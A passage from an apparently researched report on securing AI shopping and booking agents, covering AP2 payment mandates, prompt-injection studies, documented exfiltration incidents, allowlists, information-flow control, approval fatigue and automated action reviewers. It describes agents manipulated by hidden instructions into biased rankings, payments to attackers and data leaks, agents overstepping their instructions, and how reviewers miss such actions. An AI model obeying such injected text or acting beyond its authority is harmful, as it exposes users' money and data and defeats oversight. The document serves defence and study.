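| Choosing the flight | AP2 has no check here | Chosen | Chosen | Chosen under manipulation |
| Issuing the payment token | The credential provider checks the amount, payee and card | Passes | Refused | Passes |
| Accepting the order | The airline checks its name, the flight and the hash | Passes | Not reached | Passes if the flight is on the list |
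| Taking the payment | The processor checks that the payment belongs to the order | Passes | Not reached | Passes |

The standard conditions in a Checkout Mandate do not include a price limit, so the airline could accept an order for the 340-euro flight. The credential provider has to stop the purchase by withholding the payment token, without which the agent cannot pay.

The poor flight passes if it is on Ana's list, and a long list would probably include it. AP2's standard condition for goods matches exact product identifiers, which suits someone who wants a particular pair of shoes in red or blue. But Ana delegated the search because she did not know which flights existed. She would rather specify "direct" or "arriving before noon", but version 0.2 has no standard condition for either. Developers can define new conditions, so the travel company and the airlines could agree on one that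 limits the number of stops. The poor flight would then fail the airline's check of the order.

According to AP2's documentation, an injection may lead to a bad choice, but the conditions strictly limit the damage. For a single purchase, this is a real improvement on giving the agent a card, because a manipulated agent can waste up to 300 euros of Ana's money at an approved airline but cannot empty her account.

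### The test of manipulated rankings

Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested whether a seller could influence an agent in this way. They built a shopping system on the first version of AP2, with the user present, and ran all four of its agents on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The products and customers were invented. In every trial, the user wanted outdoor basketball shoes.

In one test, a dishonest seller who controlled only a product description hid instructions in it. The agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them this clearly contradicted what the user wanted. In ten trials without the instructions, the agent never ranked an unsuitable product first.

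In another test, the attacker was a customer who tried to talk the system into revealing other people's data. The system exposed another user's data in two of ten trials and attempted to access such data in three more. It accepted the attacker's claim to be someone else without checking it again. Signed mandates cannot prevent this leak, because it happens before anyone signs a payment.

With only ten trials, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 69% to 100% for the manipulated ranking and about 3% to 56% for the exposed data. The ranking test also did not measure completed purchases, and a user who was present could still have refused the order.

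The choice of model probably also mattered. Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, tested eight models on a related task, using a false service description that told the agent to send a payment to the attacker's address. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the instruction in all 180 trials, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Debi and colleagues had therefore chosen one of the most easily manipulated models. Still, a biased ranking may be harder for a model to recognise than an instruction to redirect money.

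An AP2 mandate would help in Louck's case if it restricted who could receive the payment, because the credential provider would refuse an unlisted recipient. The provider has no comparable way to detect a biased ranking. Debi and colleagues recommend scanning outside content for injections before the model reads it, and checking access to sensitive data with code that the model cannot influence.

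### The catalogue of 48 threats

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, August 2026) is a broader analysis of version 0.2. It catalogues 48 threats across five ways of building an AP2 system, such as with a single agent on each side or with a tool server shared by buyer and seller. Eight threats scored as high-risk in at least one of these designs.

The score combines *S*, a standard rating of a software flaw's severity, with *A*, which adds up ten features of AI agents that can make an attack worse. Each feature counts as 0, 0.5 or 1. The formula is

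score = 0.97 × (*S* + *A*) / 2,

and 7.0 or more counts as high. The factor 0.97 reflects the fact that the attacks were demonstrations and not real incidents. For hostile content that influences the agent before anyone signs a mandate, *S* is 8.3 and *A* is 6.5, which gives 7.2.

One person assigned the original scores. Eight outside raters then scored 25 of the threats between them, and their ratings gave the same severity band 92.5% of the time. Different people can therefore apply the method consistently, but the score does not estimate how often an attack would happen or succeed.

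The researchers demonstrated all eight high-risk threats on a system they had built. The table summarises their findings and remedies.

| Weakness | Possible result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A seller's text influences the limits that the agent asks the user to approve | A user who wanted to spend $50 approves a maximum of $80 | Show the exact maximum and any missing restriction on the payee; never let a seller's text raise a limit |
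| Companies share tools that do not check each caller's role | A competitor uses functions meant only for the credential provider | Require a signed identity and role for every tool call |
| A credential provider does not separate its merchants' records | One merchant obtains payment tokens that belong to another's customers | Label every record with its merchant and check the label on each request |
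| An agent accepts an inexact match when it looks for AP2 support | The purchase falls back to version 0.1 and loses newer protections | Require an exact match and stop if there is none |
| Payment companies trust fraud-risk data that nobody has signed | A fraudster with a stolen card avoids an extra identity check | Accept only signed risk data from an authorised source |

The $80 case is the most relevant to Ana. The user signed the higher limit after reading a misleading explanation for it, so every later check compared the purchase with the wrong limit. An accurate confirmation screen could have prevented this. The companies that build and run the system are responsible for the other remedies, and Ana could not tell whether they had applied them.

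Some of these weaknesses come from how a company sets up its system rather than from AP2's rules. For example, AP2's documentation puts risk data inside the signed Payment Mandate, but Aviv and colleagues found that Google's sample code let the shopping agent alter that data. They built their own system because no complete public one existed, and they did not test how a bank or card network would respond if AP2 failed. Existing fraud checks might stop some of these payments.

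### Flaws in the reference code

Louck reported 14 flaws in AP2 version 0.2.0 in July 2026. Eight were in both of Google's sample implementations (Python and Go) or in code they share. Three affected only the Python version, because the Go version handled those points correctly. The remaining three were gaps in the specification. Louck demonstrated 13 of the flaws by analysing the code and also confirmed one on a running system.

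A customer could spend a payment token twice if the program checks whether the token has been used and only then records its use, because two simultaneous requests can both pass the check before either is recorded. In Louck's tests of this flaw, two processes running at once spent the same money twice in 30% to 57% of trials, depending on the length of the gap between the check and the record, while a single process never did. Making the check and the record one indivisible step reduced double spending to zero. The flaw does not depend on which model the agent uses, so a more cautious model would not help.

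Louck also built an intermediary program that checks requests between agents and payment services. It blocked the AP2 attacks it was tested against and, in a separate test, let through all 10,000 harmless requests. It could not address six of the AP2 flaws because they occur inside AP2's own programs.

One of the specification gaps is open to dispute. Louck writes that AP2 does not enforce restrictions on the payee, but the documentation for version 0.2 requires the credential provider to check every condition in an open mandate, including any list of permitted payees. If the mandate omits that list, as in the $80 case, the provider has no payee restriction to enforce.

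Google's bug bounty programme declined Louck's submissions. The findings concern sample code, so they do not prove that a commercial AP2 service has the same flaws. But developers often start from such samples and may copy the mistakes.

### What a valid mandate proves

If every check succeeds, a valid pair of closed mandates proves that:

- the holders of particular keys signed these records;
- nobody has changed the records since;
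- the payment belongs to this order;
- the purchase met the signed conditions, if the user was absent.

A signed mandate does not necessarily prove that Ana signed it herself, because AP2 allows a "trusted agent provider" to sign with its own key after obtaining the user's consent. In Ana's case, that provider could be the travel company, and the airline and payment companies would have to trust its assurance that she had agreed. If she later accused the company of inventing her consent, the main evidence against her would be a mandate the company had signed itself. A signature made with a key on Ana's phone that only she could unlock would be much stronger evidence.

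Even her own signature would not show that she understood the conditions or that they matched what she wanted. It also would not show what influenced the agent's choice, so the mandates for the good 280-euro flight and the poor 290-euro one would look equally valid.

Mandates also do not limit the personal data that the agent reveals while shopping. AP2 can keep card details from the agent and hide unused conditions from the merchant, but the agent searches for a flight outside the mandates, through whatever shopping protocol the companies use. If the agent mentions Ana's hospital appointment in the special requests box, the airline receives that information whether or not she signs a mandate. A Checkout Mandate might also preserve the note as part of the order.

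### Evidence in a dispute

Ana might complain to her bank that she never wanted the ticket. AP2 provides four records for such a case: the Checkout Mandate, the Payment Mandate and a receipt for each. The shopping agent may hold all four. The merchant may hold the Checkout Mandate and its receipt, and the payment companies may hold the Payment Mandate and its receipt.

An investigator verifies both mandates, recomputes the hash from the airline's signed order and checks that both mandates contain it. Each receipt must also match its mandate. If every check passes, the records show which order the airline offered, which payment someone authorised and whether the companies accepted it.

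These records would help Ana if the airline had charged 340 euros despite her signed limit. They would count against her if she complained about the poor 290-euro flight, because they would show that the purchase met her conditions. To prove manipulation, she would need the fare description and the agent's logs, which AP2 does not require anyone to keep.

The evidence can also point to the wrong company. Aviv and colleagues note that a marketplace may sign an order under its own name while another company sets the price and supplies the goods. If Ana's agent used a booking site, the mandate might name only the site.

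AP2's specification does not cover how to resolve a dispute, how long companies must keep the records, how an investigator obtains them or who bears the loss. AP2's designers intend the records to help card networks write those rules.

### The move to the FIDO Alliance

Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that develops standards for passkeys, and Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 lets agents, merchants and payment companies communicate a user's authorisation. Verifiable Intent provides evidence of that authorisation, which each party can check independently. It ties the user's identity to a key, records the user's limits and uses selective disclosure. It can also work with protocols other than AP2.

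AP2 remains at version 0.2, and two FIDO Alliance working groups, one for agent authentication and one for payments, are continuing to standardise it. In September 2026, the alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, was still calling for the industry to set common standards for a user's authorisation and limits (World Economic Forum, *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards*, 2026).

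Card companies also have to carry this information through their own systems. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that merchants, banks and card networks do not routinely exchange a record of what a consumer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo has published for comment a draft framework that would give them access to such a record.

Agents are already shopping. According to Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, Meta said in October that shopping was the most common use of its Muse agent, with an average purchase of more than $200. As of August, Aviv and colleagues had found no complete public AP2 system, so Ana could not have counted on finding an airline that would check her mandate.

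## Restricting where an agent can send data

Mandates limit what Ana's agent can spend, but the agent could still send her passport scan to a stranger. To steal the scan, the stranger has to deceive the agent and receive the file. If the agent has no way to send data to the stranger, the stranger can't get the scan even by deceiving the agent.

Restricting where an agent can send data works because ordinary code outside the model enforces the restriction, as with a credential vault. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes training and system prompts, which shape what an agent tends to do, from limits on its environment, which determine what it can do.

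In February 2026, a researcher testing Anthropic's defences persuaded an employee to run a prompt in Claude Code that included a request to send the machine's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a detector that looks for departures from the user's wishes would not have caught the theft. Anthropic concluded that only controls on the agent's environment could have stopped it, by blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach.

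Blocking the way out does not prevent harm that needs no outside recipient, such as the deletion of Ana's files.

### The ways out

| Way out | How data leaves | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Web request | Whoever runs the site receives the address and anything submitted | The agent searches for fares or fills in a booking form |
| Message | The recipient reads it | The agent writes to the conference organiser |
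| Displayed image | The program that shows the agent's answer fetches the image from an outside server, which receives the image's address | A list of flights includes an airline's logo |
| Shared file | Anyone with access to the file or its link can open it | The agent puts her itinerary in a shared folder |

Displayed images are easy to overlook as a way for data to leak, because the agent calls no tool and the user clicks nothing. In the GitHub screenshot leaks, the data got out through shared files, without an attacker.

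### Lists of allowed destinations

The usual control is an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations. A program between the agent and the network checks each request against the list and refuses any whose destination isn't on it. Codex has an allowlist setting, which also limits the types of web request the agent may make. Claude Code's sandbox denies network access by default.

A list of allowed sites works better when the agent's task involves known sites than when it has to search. If Ana's agent may contact only three airlines, it cannot find a cheaper fare on a fourth. The travel company could instead split the job between two agents. One would search the open web with only her dates and destination, and the other would hold her passport number and contact only the chosen airline.

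Another defence is to stop an agent from composing web addresses itself, so that it cannot write private data into them. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude could open only addresses that the user had provided or that came from earlier searches and fetched pages. In September 2025, Willison noted that this restriction is weaker when developers paste outside text into the user's messages, as they often do, because the tool then treats any address in that text as the user's own. He considered a list of allowed domains much stronger, provided that none of the domains could pass data to an attacker, which he called tricky to ensure.

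### Four routes that leaked

In each of these cases, data could leave by a route that the product permitted.

- **Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025.** Salesforce assumed that it could trust every domain on its list for images, but one had expired, and researchers who controlled only a sales enquiry registered it and received data about other potential customers. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that by 8 September Salesforce had recovered the domain and begun to block agents from sending output to untrusted addresses.
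- **Claude Cowork, January 2026.** Anthropic assumed that its own service was a safe destination for its desktop agent, but an outsider who controlled one file in the user's folder could receive the others through a separate Anthropic account. A program in the sandbox now rejects requests to that service unless they carry the session's own token.
- **Microsoft Copilot Cowork, May 2026.** Microsoft assumed that an agent needed no approval to message its own user, but opening such a message could give an outsider who had written part of an installed skill access to the user's files. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a setting that administrators can use to reduce the risk, but no fix from Microsoft.
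- **Claude's web fetch tool, July 2026.** Anthropic assumed that links on a page Claude had already fetched were safe to follow, but a researcher who controlled a website used them to learn a user's name, home city and employer. Willison reports that Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

The known repairs blocked routes for sending data out and did not change the models. The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) quotes Noma, the security company that found the Salesforce flaw, as blaming the model's inability to distinguish data from instructions. Salesforce's fix does not depend on correcting that inability.

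A major drawback of the administrators' setting for Copilot Cowork is that it blocks downloads of the protected files, so people can view them only in a browser and cannot print them or open them in Word or Excel. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring for AI products, reported that its demonstration worked in all five trials.

After the Cowork case, Anthropic began to treat an allowlist as a grant of capabilities rather than a filter on destinations. An agent allowed to reach a domain can use every function there. For instance, if an airline's website can email an itinerary to any address, an agent with access to the site can also send messages. A safer list would specify the functions and the account as well as the domain.

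Isolation also hides the agent from its owner's security tools. Companies found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine that contains Cowork. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. The logs may also reveal little, because a theft through a permitted service looks like any other authorised request.

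### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that blocks many of the ways data can leave. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for business and institutional plans. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts.

In this mode, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. It also cannot retrieve images from the web, download files for analysis or let code written in its Canvas editor use the network. Deep research and agent mode are off. On personal accounts, ChatGPT also cannot access connected services live or change data in them where doing so would conflict with this mode's protections.

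According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the mode does not disable file uploads, conversation sharing or memory, and it does not change Codex's network access. In company-managed workspaces, connected apps remain available if an administrator allows them. OpenAI advises administrators to judge an action that changes data by who could see the result, since a comment on a public page could pass data to anyone, while an entry in a private log may be safe.

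Even in Lockdown Mode, hidden instructions can reach ChatGPT through a stored page or an uploaded file and distort its answer. OpenAI does not guarantee that the mode prevents all data theft, and says risks remain from enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques.

Ana could not book her flight in this mode, because it turns off agent mode and shopping agents. She could upload the conference emails and ask which dates to fly, but any fares from stored pages might be out of date. To do more, she could turn the mode off for a single chat, but private details that ChatGPT had saved to memory may be available in that chat.

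Willison praised the design because its restrictions are deterministic and no AI system decides when to apply them. He also inferred from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined data thief. OpenAI considers the mode unnecessary for most users but recommends it for people who handle sensitive data.

### Information-flow control

An allowlist checks where a request is going but not which data it contains. Information-flow control, a method dating from the 1970s, checks both. Every piece of data carries a label recording where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from the data inherits the label, and ordinary code checks the labels before each tool call.

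Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, illustrate it with two marks, *U* for untrusted and *S* for secret. A label *L* is a set containing either mark, both or neither. For a value computed from *x* and *y*,

*L*(*f*(*x*, *y*)) = *L*(*x*) ∪ *L*(*y*).

Ana's passport number has the label {*S*}, and an airline's public fare page has the label {*U*}. An email in her mailbox from a stranger has the label {*U*, *S*}, because a stranger wrote it and her correspondence is private. If the agent combines the fare page and the passport number in one message, the message also has the label {*U*, *S*}.

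The travel company can then write rules for each tool. Data marked *S* may not go to a website without specific permission, and data marked *U* may not determine who receives a payment. The first rule protects confidentiality, and the second protects integrity by preventing outsiders from controlling important actions. Neither rule requires the program to recognise an attack.

### CaMeL and Ana's booking

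Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) applies this method to agents and uses a two-model arrangement that Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a *privileged* model that plans the task without reading untrusted content, and a *quarantined* model that reads that content but has no tools. Each value in CaMeL has a list of permitted readers instead of the single mark *S*.

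Ana's booking could work like this:

1. The privileged model reads her request and writes a short program. The program finds the organiser's email, extracts the dates, checks her calendar, searches for flights and pays for a suitable one.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. When the program needs the dates, the interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model. It stores the dates that come back with a label naming the email as their source and Ana and the organiser as permitted readers.
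4. Before the search, the interpreter checks whether the flight-search service may receive the dates. The service is not on the list of readers, so the travel company needs a rule that lets travel dates go there.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter checks that the price is under 300 euros and that the payee came from a trusted source.

Suppose the email also contains hidden instructions to send out the passport scan. The quarantined model may try to follow them, but it has no tool for sending anything. It returns its answer to the interpreter as data and cannot give the privileged model new instructions. The program contains no step that sends the scan, so the scan is not leaked.

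The hidden instructions could still make the quarantined model return the wrong dates. A rule can block a payee taken from an email, but the dates have to come from the email, so Ana might end up with a ticket for the wrong week.

CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. In Anthropic's exercise, the harmful instruction was in the employee's prompt, so a privileged model might have included it in the plan. The check on who may read the data could still have stopped the transfer, but only if the credentials were labelled to exclude the outside recipient.

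### Results and successors

In its original 2025 evaluation, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the simulated environment used in the banking study, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. Garby and colleagues later found a larger drop on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share it completed. Those checks stop an attacker from manipulating the data in a legitimate tool call, so a company that turned them off to get more work done would give up much of the protection.

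Three designs from 2026 address different weaknesses. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole plan before it runs. CaMeL examines one tool call at a time, so it cannot easily express a requirement about what must happen later. In CaMeLoT, Ana's travel company could require that

Always(reserved(seat) ⇒ Eventually(paid(seat) or released(seat))),

which means that the agent must eventually pay for or release every seat it reserves. A program called a model checker examines the possible paths through the plan. If one breaks the rule, the checker returns that path as a counterexample and the planning model tries to repair the plan. This happens before the agent has contacted anyone, so there is no half-finished booking to undo.

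The checker treats a loop as if it could run any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans. It also cannot check facts that the agent has not yet discovered, such as whether a fare is below 300 euros, so CaMeL still checks those during the task.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents that communicate. It also explains a practical difficulty with the original design. The privileged model writes a program to process a tool's output before seeing any of it, so it needs an exact description of the output's format. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions lack this, so the researchers had to add it. They call this a modest, one-time job for a given set of tools. The job would be larger for Ana's agent, which may visit an airline's website for the first time and find a form that nobody has described.

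Garby and colleagues concentrate on whether the labels themselves are reliable. They found ways for secrets to escape CaMeL's tracking, and argue that such mistakes are easy to make where the tracked part of a system meets the rest. Their own system, LLMbda, is a small programming language in which every operation passes on labels. They proved with the proof checker Lean that it satisfies a version of *noninterference*. Roughly, if two runs have inputs *s* and *s*′ that differ only in their secrets, then for any output *o* that an outsider can see,

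Pr(*o* | *s*) = Pr(*o* | *s*′).

The outsider therefore learns nothing about the secrets from the output, but might still infer something from whether the program finishes. This guarantee applies to every program in the language, including code that a model writes during the task.

With its policy checks on, an agent built in LLMbda completed about as many of the banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off. Attacks on the LLMbda agent succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, or about 0.15%. These results weaken the case that strict tracking must make an agent much less useful, although they come from one set of simulated tasks. The proof establishes that the system tracks and enforces labels correctly, but people still have to choose rules that forbid the right actions.

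### The Agents Rule of Two

Information-flow control requires someone to build an agent around it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) is a simpler rule for deciding which powers to combine. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
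- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, the agent should not work unsupervised. The developer could have a person approve its actions or use another reliable check instead. The developer can also start a new session with an empty context between stages.

Meta's rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but covers more kinds of harm. The trifecta describes data theft, so its third element is a way to send data out. The rule's third property includes any change the agent can make, such as deleting a file or buying a ticket. Its second property includes access to sensitive systems, even if the agent sees no private data there.

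Suppose Ana's wallet fills in her card and personal details where the model cannot read them. If the agent also has no access to her mailbox or calendar, it has no private data for an attacker to steal, and the trifecta is incomplete. But the agent still reads airline pages, can use her card and can make a purchase, so Meta's rule requires supervision. This is sensible because a dishonest fare description could lead the agent to buy the wrong flight.

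Splitting Ana's task into sessions would help with some of this. The first session could read the conference emails, with no way to send anything, and return only the dates. The second could start afresh with those dates and deal with the airline. If the first session instead passed on a free-text summary, the summary could include hidden instructions from an email. The second session would still have all three properties when it paid, so Ana would have to approve the purchase or the travel company would need another reliable check.

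An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. For example, one that reads text from strangers and can change things, but has no access to anything sensitive, might flood an airline with false reservations. The rule limits the worst outcomes, but designers still have to consider other harms.

### When an allowed recipient receives too much

Ana's agent has to contact the airline, so any workable allowlist of destinations includes it. If the agent writes her hospital appointment in the special requests box, the allowlist lets the note through with the rest of the booking. *DelegateGuard* proved that no check on destinations alone can stop this leak.

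Labels can do better, because the interpreter would refuse to send the note: the appointment came from Ana's calendar, and the airline is not among the calendar's permitted readers. But the interpreter would also refuse to send her return date if the agent had worked that out from the calendar. A label records where a value came from, so the harmless date would be restricted in the same way as the private note.

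The travel company therefore has to make exceptions. In LLMbda, an exception is an explicit step in the program, so a reviewer can find it more easily. An exception to the integrity rules leaves the confidentiality guarantee intact, and vice versa. But someone still has to decide which exceptions are appropriate.

How much data an exception can leak depends on the form of data it allows. An exception for "one date within the next year" lets through at most log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. An exception for a text box of 200 characters, each with 64 possible symbols, lets through up to 200 × 6 = 1,200 bits, which is more than enough for the hospital note. The company could allow dates, names and passport numbers in their proper fields and leave the text box empty unless Ana fills it in herself.

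This would stop the agent from sending the hospital note but not from answering an intrusive required question. The airline designs the form, so a rule that permits everything the form requires would also permit answers to questions the airline has no good reason to ask. Checks on form content have the same weakness.

The labels also do not control what happens to the data after it arrives. Garby and colleagues point out that this kind of guarantee holds only where the data is tracked, and the airline's own computers are outside that tracking. The airline could keep Ana's passport number for years or pass it to a marketing company. The model's supplier is also a permitted recipient, even if the list of allowed websites is short.

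## Human approval and automated checks

A list of allowed destinations cannot catch the hospital note on the airline's form, because catching it requires judging the particular message. Ana can judge it herself if the agent asks her to approve each action, or a second model can review the action for her. An alarm can also detect signs that a secret is leaking, then stop the agent or warn its owner.

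### Approval fatigue

Asking the user for approval is the simplest of these safeguards, but people pay less attention as requests accumulate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts at the time of that article and 97% by August 2026.

A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most requests are harmless. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This figure is more informative because users have evidently read the plans they reject, though they may dislike the design rather than see a danger. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. One practitioner refused several requests, saw the agent continue by another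 route, and could not tell whether it still respected the limit.

Some users turn off approval prompts, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links user review to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed all actions in advance, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) put much of the blame on developers. They argue that users lack the means to check an agent's work and that long use of AI weakens the skills needed to do so.

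### The study of 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison between people and auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

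The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode would have blocked it 89% of the time. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out how often both, only one, or neither would stop the command.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' refusals to auto mode's 937 blocks would have caught only six more commands.

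The comparison shows that frequent prompts about technical commands are a weak safeguard. Fatigue is part of the reason, since testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue does not explain why the early rate was already low. The testers had none of their own files or money at stake, and some may not have understood the commands. Anthropic, which sells the reviewer, did not report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions.

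Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

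### A rare approval of a payment

The study is a poor guide to how Ana would treat a request to pay 280 euros for a flight. Such a request could come once, in plain language, as AP2's approval screen does, and it would concern her own money. Two smaller experiments are closer to her situation.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise a simulated assistant as it handled a day of emails, appointments and an airport trip. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task. The prompts described every action in plain words.

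People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, far more than the testers' 13.6%, although the actions were different and often milder. Even so, 12 of 34 people approved $12 travel insurance that nobody had asked for, and 11 of 34 approved a $25 lounge pass. Some may have wanted the insurance, and no one was spending real money.

For another group, an automated reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, who approved 46.1% of them. The last group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions referred to them. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison is not fully randomised. But the group's choices suggest that people who can set a firm limit often prefer to decide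 later.

Better explanations seem to help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. In one scenario, the user allows an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent asks to send the auditor a file it has built from raw invoices. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks harmless in an ordinary prompt.

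| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

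Supplying the facts produced most of the improvement, and the further gain from reorganising them may be due to chance. People might be less alert in ordinary use, where nearly all requests would be safe, than in this study, where half were unsafe.

A good approval screen would show Ana the flight, the total price and the payee next to her original limit. It should also say whether she can undo the purchase, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends.

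### Automated action review

A reviewing model does not get tired. Claude Code's auto mode works like this:

1. Low-risk operations, such as reading files or editing them within the project, go ahead without review.
2. For anything else, the reviewing model makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs on the side of blocking.
3. If that decision is to block, the model considers the action again and reasons before it decides.
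4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the program turns to the user.

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content the agent has read. This keeps hostile text in an email away from the reviewer and prevents the agent from arguing for a bad decision. But the reviewer may also lack facts it needs, such as whose booking a reference number belongs to.

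In Anthropic's tests, an early version of the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

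*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, which reviews only actions that would leave the agent's sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the reviewer refused seven. On synthetic tests, it caught 99.3% of prompt injections aimed at running outside code or sending data out, and 90.3% of cases in which the agent exceeded its authority. OpenAI's researchers do not expect such a system to provide deterministic guarantees.

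Reviewers do much worse when the user has not stated the limits. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as deleting old files without specifying whose. The reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. In 132 of the 143 cases, the action broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output, so the reviewer could not have known it. Stronger reviewing models did not consistently help.

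The researchers then added the missing rules to the requests and submitted the same actions again. The reviewers now approved 8% to 26% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. With the rules in place from the start, the agents proposed no out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

These results are compatible with auto mode's 89%. A reviewer can recognise a clearly dangerous command without any context, but can't tell that cancelling a flight is wrong without knowing that Ana still wants it. If she asks her agent to tidy up her bookings, a reviewer may let it cancel the July flight to her parents. If she adds that the agent may change only the Lisbon booking, the reviewer can check the cancellation against that rule.

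### Instructions to keep a secret

A developer can also instruct the agent to keep a secret. In *The Framing Gap* (August 2026), Rahman and Kim measured how much the wording of that instruction matters. Their agent held a fake secret while summarising web pages that contained hidden instructions to disclose it. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model.

| Instruction to the agent | Trials with a leak |
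|---|---|
| No confidentiality policy | 38.1% |
| An ordinary policy | 31.9% |
| A policy that named specific behaviours, without a catch-all | 48.8% |
| A policy that named them and forbade disclosure in any form | 0% |

The smaller differences mean little, because two runs of an identical test gave 31.9% and 40.0%. The broad policy's result is much clearer, with no leaks in 120 trials, though the true leak rate could still be as high as about 2.5%. Rahman and Kim consider even this policy brittle, because it works only if the model recognises every form of disclosure as covered.

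They also used a separate model only to check pages for such instructions. It flagged the hostile page in all 80 trials and flagged no clean pages. The researchers had told it what to look for, so they treat the 100% detection rate as an upper bound.

### Canary tokens as alarms

Dragos used canary tokens, which are fake secrets, to detect leaks at model suppliers. A developer can also plant these tokens in an agent's context, beside the real credentials. If one appears in the agent's output, a program can block the message and raise an alarm.

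Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, built a prototype that does this, which they published in June. It generates canaries that imitate the format and character patterns of real credentials, then scans whatever the agent writes. Suppose that the context contains *m* real credentials and *k* canaries, and that a thief who cannot tell them apart takes one at random. Then

Pr(alarm) = *k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*),

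where *β* is the share of leaked canaries that the scanner misses. With one real password, four canaries and a *β* of 1%, the chance of an alarm is 4/5 × 0.99, or about 79%.

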